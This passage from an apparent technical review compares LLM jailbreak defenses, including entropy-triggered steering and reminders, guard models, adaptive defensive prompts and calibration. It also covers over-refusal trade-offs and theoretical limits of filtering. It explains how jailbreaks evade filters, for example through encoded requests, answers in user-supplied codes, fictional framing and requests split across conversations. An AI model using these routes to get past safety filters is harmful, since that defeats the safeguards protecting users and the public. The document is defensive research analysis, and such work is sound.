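| None | 38.14 / 5.60 | 41.43 / 5.00 | 30.29 / 13.73 |
| CAST | 63.43 / 5.00 | 42.00 / 4.40 | 34.14 / 18.07 |
| InferAligner | 71.86 / 19.53 | 65.86 / 6.60 | 70.71 / 25.57 |
| AdaSteer | 91.86 / 2.13 | 91.71 / 8.90 | 85.86 / 7.20 |
| TERM | 97.00 / 1.43 | 98.43 / 0.60 | 89.29 / 6.77 |

CAST applies a steering vector only when a prompt's activations meet a preset condition. Zhao and colleagues attribute its weak results to this condition, which distinguishes plain harmful requests from benign ones but misses jailbreaks that resemble benign prompts. InferAligner takes its directions from a safety-trained reference model and also uses a gate to decide when to apply them. None of the four other defenses in the comparison stopped as many attacks on average as AdaSteer.

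TERM has the best averages on all three models, but its lead over AdaSteer is less certain than the table suggests. The average success rates for the undefended models and all seven rival defenses match, to two decimal places, those Zhao and colleagues published in 2025. Dang and colleagues state that every defense was tested on the same prompts, but the match suggests they reused the earlier figures.

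The Cipher results suggest that test conditions differed between experiments. In the main comparison, all three undefended models stop none of the Cipher attacks. But on Llama-3.1-8B, two weakened versions of TERM, which barely improve on the undefended average, stop 99% of them. Dang and colleagues tested nine additional models, which stop between 91% and 99% with no defense. Most of TERM's apparent success against Cipher may therefore come from a difference in prompts or scoring.

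Without Cipher, TERM would average 96.7% on Llama against AdaSteer's 93.5%, and 98.7% on Qwen against 92.3%. On Gemma the two would be nearly equal, at 87.5% for TERM and 87.7% for AdaSteer. Other attacks may have changed too, and not always in TERM's favor. Undefended Llama stops 57% of attacks that use a persona called AIM, while both weakened versions stop none.

A separate comparison of TERM with AlphaSteer, a newer steering method, covered six of the attacks. AlphaSteer stopped more of them on Gemma (99.3% against TERM's 89.2%), but it refused 20.8% of XSTest's benign prompts, while TERM refused 5.2%.

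With TERM, Llama ran at 94.3% of its undefended speed. Scores on a broad test of knowledge changed little, but accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell by 2.7 percentage points for Llama, 3.8 for Qwen and 0.1 for Gemma.

### What the baseline contributes

Dang and colleagues removed parts of TERM on Llama-3.1-8B, with these results:

| Version | Attacks stopped | Benign prompts refused |
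|---|---|---|
| Full TERM | 97.00% | 1.43% |
| Without the prompt's baseline | 93.71% | 77.83% |
| Without accumulation | 94.00% | 83.40% |
| Without scaling | 40.86% | 4.63% |
| Without reversal | 41.71% | 3.30% |

Removing the baseline hardly affects protection but makes the model refuse most of the benign prompts. Dang and colleagues conclude that the baseline helps TERM avoid unnecessary intervention. They don't say what they replaced it with. If they set it to zero, nearly every entropy reading would count as a positive deviation, so C would approach 1 and TERM would reverse the layer's update at almost every token of every answer.

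On that reading, the result shows that constant reversal is a bad idea, but not that each prompt needs its own baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the average entropy of benign prompts, might also prevent constant reversal, but Dang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Varying the number of prompt tokens in the baseline from 2 to 256 left the defense success rate at exactly 99.0% and XSTest over-refusal at exactly 1.2%. This is surprising, since averaging over different stretches of the prompt should change the baseline and at least a few answers. Perhaps the exact baseline hardly matters, or perhaps the setting had no effect in this test.

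The 83.40% over-refusal rate across the two benign sets without accumulation is also hard to explain. Setting ρ to zero would remove accumulation and, as in the example, end most reversals sooner. Reducing ρ from 0.5 to 0.3 raised over-refusal on XSTest only from 1.2% to 2.4%. The much larger increase without accumulation suggests that this version of TERM differed in some other way.

The last two rows are for TERM without scaling and without reversal. Unscaled deviations are usually small, so most would fall below the threshold of 0.3 and cause almost no intervention. Without reversal, TERM can reduce the layer's update to zero but can't subtract it, and protection is barely better than with no defense. Subtracting the update therefore seems to stop most of the attacks.

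### Rising entropy as a sign of a jailbreak

Dang and colleagues also tested several signals as detectors, without letting TERM intervene. They used 650 jailbreaks and 550 benign prompts on each of the three main models. They set each signal's alarm threshold so that at most 5% of benign answers in the training data would reach it within 32 tokens.

The detector caught almost no jailbreaks when it treated high C as the warning sign. A version that used the direction of change associated with attacks caught 77.3%, compared with 75.1% for the raw level of attention entropy, and raised slightly fewer false alarms (4.4% against 5.1%). Its clearest advantage was speed. It caught 64.9% of jailbreaks by the fourth step, while raw entropy caught 45.5%.

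This is the study's closest comparison between a fixed level and a prompt's own baseline, and the difference in final detection is small. The result also makes it harder to explain how TERM works, because TERM intervenes when C is high, and high C was a poor sign of a jailbreak. Some of TERM's selectivity may come from the intervention affecting prompts differently. On Llama, Dang and colleagues found that it moved activations towards refusal for GCG attacks and away from refusal for XSTest prompts, but they don't establish why.

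The choice of benign prompts strongly affects how well attention entropy separates them from harmful ones, as it did for the score that Nikolenko and colleagues tested. The best layers had an AUROC close to 1.0 when the benign prompts were mathematics problems, but many layers were close to or below 0.5 when they were ordinary harmless instructions.

### Where TERM helps little

TERM's benefits varied widely on other models:

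| Model | Attacks stopped, without and with TERM | Benign prompts refused, without and with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.57% → 87.00% | 12.57% → 12.13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.71% → 68.43% | 4.74% → 3.97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.71% → 79.14% | 2.87% → 7.40% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.71% → 63.29% | 8.67% → 11.74% |

On Qwen3-8B, the gain was under two percentage points. TERM improved protection on Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-4B but also raised over-refusal, which more than doubled on Qwen3-14B. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3-1.7B gained far more than either larger Qwen3 model.

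TERM also did worse than no defense on some prompts, which the averages don't show. On Qwen3-14B, it stopped about 103 of 650 attacks that had succeeded without it, but let through about 56 attacks that the undefended model had blocked. It also caused 33 new refusals among 550 benign prompts and removed nine.

The layer that TERM modifies also matters a lot. On Llama, reversing updates in the last layer instead of layer 12 raised XSTest over-refusal to between 96.4% and 98.8%. A developer would therefore need to choose the layer for each model and test that choice on hard benign prompts.

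### A safety reminder triggered by low entropy

SafeRemind, the defense proposed by Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, also intervenes while a model is writing, but its trigger is low entropy. It is for reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. At each line break in the reasoning, SafeRemind computes the predictive entropy of the next token. If the entropy is below 0.5, it inserts a prepared passage containing a question about whether the request could be harmful, a list of kinds of harmful content, and a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough. The model then continues its reasoning with the passage included. By default, SafeRemind inserts the passage at most once.

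Kim and colleagues based the trigger on 87 responses to harmful requests. GPT-4.1 labeled each paragraph of the reasoning as questioning the request's safety, refusing, pursuing harm or none of these. Average entropy was 1.30 just before the questioning paragraphs and between 1.45 and 1.55 before the others. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as "decision-locking", when the model has committed to a line of reasoning and may need a prompt to reconsider.

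Low entropy just before such a paragraph may have a simpler explanation. Reasoning models often begin these paragraphs with a stock word like "Wait". If that word is very likely to come next, entropy will be low whether or not the model has committed to anything.

Even so, the reminder raised the share of safe answers to JailbreakBench's harmful requests from 53% to 90% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, as classified by Llama Guard 3. It raised the share from 62% to 97% when Kim and colleagues disguised the requests with DeepInception. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell only from 88.4% to 86.2%, but refusals of XSTest's benign prompts rose from 4.4% to 19.2%. Some of these may not have been refusals, because the count relied on matching a list of phrases that included the word "illegal".

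Kim and colleagues then varied the threshold and also tried the opposite rule, inserting the reminder when entropy was above the threshold.

| Threshold | Below it: safe answers | Below it: benign refusals | Above it: safe answers | Above it: benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 19.2% | 90% | 24.4% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 27.2% | 86% | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 27.6% | 73% | 8.8% |
| 2.0 | 96% | 28.0% | 57% | 4.4% |

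With the original rule, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 increased safety by six percentage points and over-refusal by 8.8 points. A higher threshold makes the reminder easier to trigger, so more benign prompts receive it or receive it earlier. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for defenses that monitor a model's internal signals, where stronger intervention could sharply raise over-refusal even when few harmful answers were left to prevent.

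The table only weakly supports low entropy as the right moment to intervene. Inserting the reminder when entropy was above 1.0 worked almost as well as inserting it when entropy was below 0.5, with four fewer safe answers out of 100 and two fewer refusals out of 250. Most of the benefit may come from the reminder itself rather than its timing.

Inserting the reminder into the reasoning every time made all the answers safe, but it raised benign refusals to 31.6% and lowered mathematics accuracy to 79.6%. An entropy trigger is therefore useful for limiting the number of reminders, but a random trigger might do the same. For activation steering, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares a random trigger with triggers based on high entropy or on a rise in entropy from one token to the next, all calibrated to intervene on the same share of tokens. A similar test would show how much SafeRemind's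 timing contributes.

### Why the two triggers don't conflict

SafeRemind acts when predictive entropy is low, while TERM acts when attention entropy rises, and these two measures need not change together. A model can spread its attention evenly over a long passage and still be almost certain of the next word. The two measures also differed as detectors on the three models that Dang and colleagues monitored, where next-token entropy caught only 16.0% of jailbreaks within 32 tokens, compared with 75.1% for attention entropy.

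The interventions also have different purposes. SafeRemind prompts the model to reconsider when entropy is low, whether or not its reasoning is harmful. This may sometimes happen when the model is already about to refuse, since Shen and colleagues found that refusals have lower predictive entropy than harmful answers. The reminder does little damage in those cases because it is unlikely to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. TERM changes how one layer processes the next token when attention entropy rises.

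They also compare entropy with different baselines. SafeRemind uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every prompt, while TERM uses the prompt's own baseline, so the same attention entropy might be a rise for one prompt and a fall for another. Kim and colleagues consider their fixed threshold a limitation and suggest one that adapts to the prompt or to the reasoning so far.

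## What each kind of criterion catches and misses

Pu and colleagues argue that a defense based on entropy can recognise jailbreaks that a fixed criterion would miss. They don't set out the reasoning step by step, but it comes down to five claims:

1. Jailbreaks take many forms, and new ones keep appearing.
2. A fixed criterion recognises particular forms.
3. A fixed criterion therefore misses jailbreaks in new forms.
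4. A jailbreak changes the model's uncertainty, whatever its form.
5. A criterion that measures uncertainty therefore works on new forms too.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated claim that harmless prompts in the same forms don't change the model's uncertainty in the same way. If they do, a defense could catch every jailbreak by flagging everything unusual, but it would flag those harmless prompts too.

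### Form and content

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alert* that different attack methods can turn the same harmful request into very different prompts. Because each prompt still contains the request, a defense that recognises it could ignore the prompt's form. But some disguises hide the request from the defense while leaving it readable to the chatbot, as encoded text often does with guard models.

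Perplexity filters respond to form, since they measure how improbable the wording is. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers instead use a rule that describes forbidden subjects. Yet even classifiers trained to judge meaning can rely on surface features. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, gave guard models the single word "unsafe" as a prompt. Llama Guard put the probability that this prompt was safe at 18.2%, compared with 75.5% for a blank prompt. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 53.1% and 90.5%.

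More recent guard models have similar problems. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested several on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard blocked 23% of them and Qwen3Guard's largest version blocked 20%, while Llama Guard 4 blocked 7%. Several models were also worse at spotting a harmful phrase when it came early in a long, otherwise harmless text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that safety scores vary between paraphrases of the same text, especially in small guard models.

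Fixed criteria often encode the form of a prompt, but to very different degrees. Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard each apply one learned rule to every prompt, but one blocks more than three times as many harmless prompts as the other.

### Attacks missing from the training data

Lin and colleagues tested whether detectors miss new forms of harmful prompt. They trained or adjusted each detector using only benign prompts and plain harmful requests, then tested it on jailbreaks from AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack, which both refine prompts automatically, and CodeChameleon, which hides the request in computer code. About half of the test prompts were benign, so guessing would be right about half the time.

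| Detector | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 50.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Self-Examination | 51.8% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| GradSafe | 59.1% | 55.1% | 52.6% |
| FJD | 75.8% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
| Gradient Cuff | 74.2% | 79.5% | 25.6% |
| Alert | 96.3% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Most of the detectors did badly. JBShield, which looks for signs of harm in the model's activations, labeled nearly every prompt harmless, while Self-Examination, which asks a language model whether the prompt is harmful, labeled nearly all of them harmful. These results fit the claim that fixed criteria miss new forms of jailbreak, though the thresholds may be partly responsible. Developers usually set the thresholds for FJD and GradSafe using some jailbreaks, but Lin and colleagues deliberately withheld them.

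Alert is the exception, and it is a fixed criterion too. It uses the same weights and decision rule for every prompt, and it doesn't measure entropy. Its advantage comes from where it looks inside the model. Each layer of a modern language model computes two lists of values and multiplies them together, one pair at a time:

h = c × g

Multiplying c and g can hide a large value that appears in only one of them. If c is (3, 0.1) and g is (0.1, 3), the product is (0.3, 0.3). Lin and colleagues found that the positions in c that best separate harmful from benign prompts are mostly different from the best positions in g, with no more overlap than chance would produce, so multiplying the lists weakens both signals. Alert therefore takes c and g from the model's fourth layer before they are multiplied, trains a small classifier on each, and averages the predictions. It also gives less weight to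 tokens whose values are far from those of ordinary text, so that the disguise affects the prediction less than the request does.

On Llama 3, a classifier using the fourth layer's ordinary output was right 49% of the time on AdvBench requests disguised by AutoDAN. Switching to the values before multiplication raised this to 93.8%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 97.6%. A fixed criterion can evidently detect a new disguise if it measures the right thing.

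There are reasons to be cautious about Alert's results. Lin and colleagues chose the fourth layer after seeing how Llama 3 processed AutoDAN jailbreaks, so they already knew about that attack even though the classifier had not seen it. Alert was also right only 68.4% of the time on XSTest requests that AutoDAN had disguised for Vicuna. The benign prompts were harder than everyday instructions because they matched the harmful requests in topic and structure, but they had no disguises. Alert couldn't have learned to flag disguises because it never saw any in training, but it might still classify disguised prompts as harmful by accident.

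### Uncertainty as a common sign

MirrorShield provides the best evidence that uncertainty shifts across many forms of attack. When it defended Vicuna in tests by Pu and colleagues, none of the ten attacks succeeded more than 7.6% of the time. Its repeated questions may explain part of this result, but the protection covers gibberish, fiction and requests split into pieces.

Results from other experiments are less consistent. Uncertainty often changes when a model reads a jailbreak, but the size and direction of the change depend on the model. Jailbreaks raised Llama 3's uncertainty over its first few words but slightly lowered Vicuna's, and the middle-layer trend that Nikolenko and colleagues associate with harm runs in opposite directions in Llama and Gemma. FJD, the detector in the table whose signal is closest to predictive entropy, adds an instruction to the prompt and infers harm from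 the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. It performed well above chance on Llama 3 but not on Vicuna.

MirrorShield uses both increases and decreases in entropy as signals, but harmless prompts can also differ from their references in either direction. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless answers can also produce sustained rises in attention entropy, so they use it to set the strength of TERM's intervention and not to label prompts as harmful.

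The unstated claim about harmless prompts has the least support. The score that Nikolenko and colleagues tested ranked prompts backwards when the harmless ones resembled harmful requests. A better test would use four groups of prompts: plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless. It would show whether a score detects disguise, by rising for both disguised groups, or harm, by rising for both harmful groups. Neither Pu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues included the disguised harmless group.

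### Six prompts

The table applies both kinds of criterion to six prompts. It divides fixed criteria into perplexity filters and classifiers trained on a written policy because these two types fail on different prompts.

| Prompt | Perplexity filter | Policy-trained classifier | Entropy-guided defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a random-looking suffix | Catches (measured) | Catches most (inferred) | Catches (measured) |
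| Fluent role-play | Misses (measured) | Catches most (inferred) | Catches most (measured) |
| Encoded request | May catch (inferred) | Often misses (measured) | Inconsistent (measured for a related signal) |
| Plain harmful request | Misses (measured) | Catches most (measured) | Depends on the defense (measured) |
| Harmless crime story | Passes (inferred) | Usually passes (inferred) | May flag (inferred) |
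| Dual-use question | Same verdict for every asker (inferred) | Same verdict for every asker (inferred) | Same verdict for every asker (inferred) |

Pu and colleagues measured the results for suffixes and role-play. On Vicuna, both the perplexity filter and MirrorShield cut GCG's success rate from 89.5% to zero. DeepInception, which hides a request in layers of fiction, succeeded 45.8% of the time with or without the perplexity filter and 4.8% of the time with MirrorShield. The verdicts for policy-trained classifiers are inferred because the tests pool many kinds of attack. On one such mixture, which included GCG and AutoDAN, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%.

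*TRACE* showed that encoded requests are difficult for many guard models. Encoding produces unusual text, so a perplexity filter might catch these requests, but it might also flag harmless code. The closest measurement of how an entropy-guided defense handles encoded requests is FJD's accuracy against CodeChameleon, which ranged from 41% to 73% across three models and three sets of requests. The accuracy of Alert, which uses a fixed criterion, ranged from 85% to 99%.

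Entropy-guided defenses differ in how they handle plain harmful requests. SENTRY gives them low scores when the model refuses, because refusals are predictable, whereas MirrorShield prevented most of Vicuna's harmful answers to them. A low score is harmless if the model refuses, but models with weak safety training often don't. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that OpenChat, with no defense, answered 62.9% of such requests.

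A harmless crime story is fluent, so it should pass a perplexity filter. A good classifier should recognise that it contains no usable instructions, although WildGuard's results on PHTest suggest that some classifiers would block it. An entropy-guided defense might flag it for resembling a role-play jailbreak, but that is a guess, because researchers have tested these defenses mostly on everyday instructions and short questions.

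Dual-use questions are hard to classify because people with different intentions can ask them in the same words. A worried parent and a person planning to hurt someone could type exactly the same question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Any score computed from the prompt alone will be the same for both. The model's attention and next-token probabilities will also be the same, apart from any randomness in generating the answer, so entropy can't reveal which person is asking. A written policy at least lets a developer decide openly whether helping the first person is worth the risk of helping the second. Telling them apart would take other information, such as earlier messages or a verified account.

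### Adapting without entropy

MirrorShield and TERM both measure entropy and adapt to each prompt. A defense that adapts without measuring entropy helps show whether the entropy or the adaptation matters.

Obidov and colleagues built one called DDPO (Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization). It is a variation on the defensive prompt, which is text or a set of vectors that a developer adds to every user's prompt to encourage refusals of harmful requests. Defensive prompts are usually the same for everyone, but DDPO makes one for each prompt:

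1. Before deployment, the developer finds the layer where the model's activations for harmful and benign prompts are least alike. In the five models that Obidov and colleagues tested, it was between 62% and 81% of the way up.
2. When a user sends a prompt, DDPO takes the activations for its last token at that layer and passes them through a small neural network.
3. The network produces one vector, which DDPO inserts after the prompt as if it were another token. The remaining layers use this vector throughout the answer.

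Training changes only the small network's weights, not the chatbot's, using examples that pair harmful prompts with refusals and benign prompts with helpful answers. The jailbreaks in the training data were 50 GCG and handwritten prompts. The test used 230 new prompts of each of nine kinds, including plain harmful requests, and seven of those kinds were absent from training. Obidov and colleagues also tested with 500 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a student's request for help with an apology after "bombing" a test.

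Each cell below gives the average attack success rate, then the share of benign prompts answered. DRO, which adds fixed vectors, had the lowest average attack success rate of the three existing defensive prompts compared. The fixed version of DDPO inserts one learned vector for every prompt. It uses the same layer and training data as DDPO itself.

| Model | No defense | DRO | Fixed version of DDPO | DDPO |
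|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% / 94.5% | 1.6% / 92.4% | 12.3% / 98.6% | 0.8% / 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% / 91.5% | 40.1% / 95.4% | 22.9% / 86.8% | 0.4% / 94.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% / 90.9% | 16.2% / 85.4% | 47.2% / 96.0% | 0.7% / 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% / 69.4% | 6.1% / 76.2% | 9.5% / 70.0% | 1.4% / 93.2% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% / 96.5% | 62.9% / 98.0% | 79.3% / 99.0% | 1.0% / 95.6% |

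DDPO reduced attack success to 1.4% or less on every model while answering at least 93% of the ambiguous benign prompts. It made Llama 2, which is prone to over-refusal, both safer and more helpful. The gain over no defense is approximate because the undefended rates must come from a different sample, since no whole number of prompts out of 500 gives the 94.45% reported for Llama 3.

Some of the existing defensive prompts may also have been weak baselines. RPO, which adds a fixed suffix, cut attack success on Vicuna to 3.0%, but Vicuna then answered only 11.8% of the benign prompts. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Better tuning might have avoided this damage to the model. DDPO lowered MMLU scores by less than two points on every model.

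The comparison with the fixed version is cleaner and strongly favors adaptation, but it isn't completely even. On Llama 3, the fixed version has 4,096 trainable parameters and DDPO's network has more than four million. The network can in effect learn to recognise harmful prompts and produce a different vector for them, which one fixed vector can't do. But it applies the same recognition rule to every prompt and doesn't compute a reference for comparison. DDPO is therefore evidence for adapting the response to the prompt, as AdaSteer does, but not for the mirrors and baselines that MirrorShield and TERM use.

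LLaDA-Guard, the guard model that Lek and colleagues developed, does compute a reference for each prompt, also without measuring entropy. Most guard models read a prompt and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard assumes each label in turn and estimates how probable the prompt's words would be under it:

s = log p(prompt | unsafe) − log p(prompt | safe)

LLaDA-Guard's score is the prompt's log probability under "unsafe" minus its log probability under "safe", so a positive score means the words fit an unsafe prompt better. Like perplexity, the score is based on how surprising the words are, but unusual wording should largely cancel out because it is surprising under both labels. Suppose some harmless code has log probabilities of −405 under "unsafe" and −400 under "safe". A perplexity filter might block it, but LLaDA-Guard's score is −5, which is clearly safe. A fluent harmful request with log probabilities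 of −112 under "unsafe" and −120 under "safe" would score +8.

Averaged over six test sets, LLaDA-Guard's F1 score was 84.9%, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.8%, but it blocked only 12% of PHTest's harmless prompts, about half as many as WildGuard. The reference may therefore help more with reducing false alarms than with detection. TERM's results were similar. Without its baseline, the model stopped nearly as many attacks but refused most benign prompts. Some of LLaDA-Guard's improvement could also come from its underlying model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a text, while its rivals' models write from left to right.

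### Confidence and thresholds

A threshold is easier to choose if the score means what it appears to mean. A guard model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues measured this for nine guard models on 12 sets of prompts and answers, using expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

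Each group contains predictions with similar confidence. For example, if 80 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, and the other 20 have a confidence and an accuracy of 60%, the error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 percentage points.

WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4 points. The original Llama Guard averaged 28.5, ranging from 9.0 on OpenAI's moderation data to 68.1 on HarmBench. Most guard models were overconfident and made a large share of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

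Jailbreaks made calibration worse. On the mixture of attacks where WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%, its calibration error for prompts was 34.9 points. Overconfidence can account for at most about 13 of those points, because it can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong predictions, and an F1 score that high means at most about 13% were wrong. The rest must come from correct predictions that WildGuard made with too little confidence. A developer who set WildGuard to block only when its confidence was very high might therefore miss many jailbreaks that it had correctly identified.

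Liu and colleagues tried several corrections that don't require retraining, but none worked well in every case. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which label scores highest. It lowered WildGuard's average error for prompts only from 14.4 to 14.0. Contextual calibration, which adjusts for the model's response to a blank input, lowered the error for prompts in most of the other guard models but raised WildGuard's to 24.1.

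A guard model can also rank prompts well but be poorly calibrated. Lek and colleagues found that the Qwen3Guard models ranked prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, better than any other guard model they tested. At the standard threshold of 50%, however, the largest version had an F1 score of 68.9%, compared with 77.6% for LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard's scores could separate harmful prompts from benign ones, but 50% was the wrong threshold for ToxicChat.

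Thresholds can also fail when the chatbot changes. When Liu and colleagues used the original Llama Guard to judge answers from ten chat models, its F1 score ranged from 44.4% to 74.6%. Detectors that use the chatbot's internal workings can fail more completely. Gradient Cuff measures how much small changes affect a model's tendency to refuse, and its accuracy was 79.5% on Vicuna but 25.6% on Mistral. In two of the Mistral tests, it caught no jailbreaks and flagged about 87% of the benign prompts. A different threshold wouldn't fix this, because with those error rates the AUROC can't be higher than about 0.13, which means the detector usually ranked benign prompts as more suspicious than jailbreaks.

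Input-relative criteria have the same problem because they need thresholds too. MirrorShield's accuracy was sensitive to small changes in its threshold on the one model where Pu and colleagues varied it.

### False alarms in ordinary traffic

MirrorShield's best accuracy of 97% came from a test in which half of the prompts were jailbreaks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a defense with a 3% error rate on both jailbreaks and benign prompts would catch 97 of the 100 jailbreaks in 100,000 prompts, but it would also flag 2,997 of the 99,900 benign prompts. Only 97 of its 3,094 alarms, or about 3%, would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the defense would have to flag fewer than one benign prompt in 1,000. Anthropic's latest classifiers, which refused 0.05% of real traffic, suggest that this is possible for a fixed criterion. An evaluation would need thousands of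 benign prompts to measure such a low rate, and Pu and colleagues used only 100.

The rarity of jailbreaks also changes what a well-calibrated score means. LLaDA-Guard's threshold of zero marks even odds only if safe and unsafe prompts are equally common. If only one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, the score has to exceed log 999, or about 6.9, for a prompt to be more likely unsafe than safe. At that rate, the invented request that scored +8 would have a 75% chance of being unsafe, compared with 99.97% if the two groups were equal in size. A developer might still block prompts whose probability of being unsafe is below 50% if a missed attack would be very damaging.

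A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another defense with the same error rates examined only the flagged prompts, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 94 genuine alarms and 90 false ones would remain. The mistakes probably would be related, though, because a harmless question about poisons could mislead both defenses. Combining an entropy score with a policy-trained classifier might reduce these shared mistakes, since the two measure different things. False alarms also do less harm with a defense like MirrorShield, which doesn't refuse outright.

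### Models and attackers

The experiments mostly use small, old models. Pu and colleagues, Obidov and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues all tested open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, released in 2023 or 2024. Dang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. This is partly because these defenses need attention weights, activations or gradients, which companies rarely let outsiders see in their best models. Anthropic could test its classifiers on a leading commercial model because it owns the model.

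The results may not carry over to more capable models. Stronger safety training could make refusals more predictable, which would widen the gap in uncertainty between refusing and complying. But a more capable model might interpret encoded or fictional requests more easily, which could shrink the change in uncertainty that an entropy-guided defense depends on. Tests are needed to determine which effect would be larger.

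Most of the attacks were also existing methods aimed at the chatbot, not at the defense protecting it. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but report no attacks designed to get past DDPO. Lin and colleagues include a method called Adaptive Attack, but appear to have used it against the three chatbots and not against Alert. Lek and colleagues note that earlier research found guard models less robust under adversarial attack. Detection rates measured on existing jailbreaks therefore probably overstate how well a defense would work against someone trying to get past it.

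## Whether one defense can stop every jailbreak

*MirrorShield* first appeared as *MirrorGuard*, with "Adaptive Defense" in its title. In the second version, Pu and colleagues changed this to "Universal Defense" and listed universal defense among their contributions. The version they published in 2026 has "Dynamic Adaptive Defense" instead. Its abstract is the same as the earlier one except that "adaptive" replaces "universal", and both cite tests against ten attack methods. The reason for the change is unknown.

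Pu and colleagues call a defense adaptive when it adjusts its criterion to each prompt. Such a defense could still miss many jailbreaks. A universal defense would have to stop every kind of jailbreak, including kinds that nobody has invented yet.

### What "universal" could mean

A defense can be universal in some respects but not in others:

| Universal across | What the defense would have to do | What Pu and colleagues tested |
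|---|---|---|
| Forms of attack | Stop a harmful request in any disguise | Ten published attack methods |
| Harms | Cover every subject the developer forbids | Two collections of harmful requests |
| Models | Work on any chatbot | Three open models from 2023 |
| Languages | Work in any language the chatbot can read | Collections written in English |
| Future attacks | Stop methods that don't exist yet | No attacks designed to defeat MirrorShield |

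Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, aim for breadth across disguises and languages but cover only the subjects in their written policy.

Cunningham and colleagues, following Sharma and colleagues, define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in one subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes it as a recipe that an attacker can reuse to get accurate harmful information, rather than a single toxic remark. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models.

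A defense may fail to stop some jailbreaks even if it has no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on every forbidden question. Suppose a developer tests ten forbidden questions and finds ten jailbreaks, each working on a different question. None is universal, but an attacker who has all ten can get every answer. The defense would still be useful, because the attacker has to find a new jailbreak for each question.

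### Answers in a code the filter doesn't know

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can reliably tell from a text's meaning whether it is harmful. Their three arguments rest on different assumptions.

The first is about computer programs. Under Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore cannot block every malicious program and allow every harmless one. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also allows for a filter that is right about most programs, or one that blocks every program it can't verify.

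The second argument covers answers of limited length, so it is closer to what chatbots do. It needs three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
- A coded answer is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it.
- The filter has only the answer to go on and doesn't know which code the user has in mind.

Under these assumptions, Glukhov and colleagues prove that a consistent filter must either permit every answer or permit none. For example, a user who knows the right letter substitution can read the answer "CAT" as "GUN". Any harmless answer could stand for a harmful one in some code, so a filter that must never let a harmful answer through has to block every answer.

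The third assumption is the easiest to remove. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the code described in it. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover filters that combine prompts with answers, and Cunningham and colleagues repaired their classifiers by combining the two. Reading the prompt doesn't solve the problem completely, because a prompt can describe the code as a program, and the only general way to find out what a program does is to run it.

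The first assumption is also doubtful for real models, since disguises made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. A more capable model would presumably lose less accuracy, which would bring it closer to the model in the theorem.

The third argument applies to any filter that examines one conversation at a time. A user can split a harmful request into parts that are harmless on their own and ask for each in a separate conversation. The user has to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, so novices pose less of a danger than experts. An entropy score wouldn't help, because each request is an ordinary question with no disguise.

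Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful answers as a computer security problem. When security engineers can't fully solve a problem, they control who has access to a system and monitor how people use it. This approach seems a sensible response to the third argument in particular, since monitoring an account across conversations could reveal a pattern that no single conversation contains.

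### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter normally has to use much less computing power than the chatbot it protects. If the filter were equally powerful, the developer could use it as the chatbot, but would then need a way to make it safe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make filtering impossible.

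Their main theorem applies to any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. For each such source, under the theorem, some language model has a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts take about as long to produce as the harmless ones.

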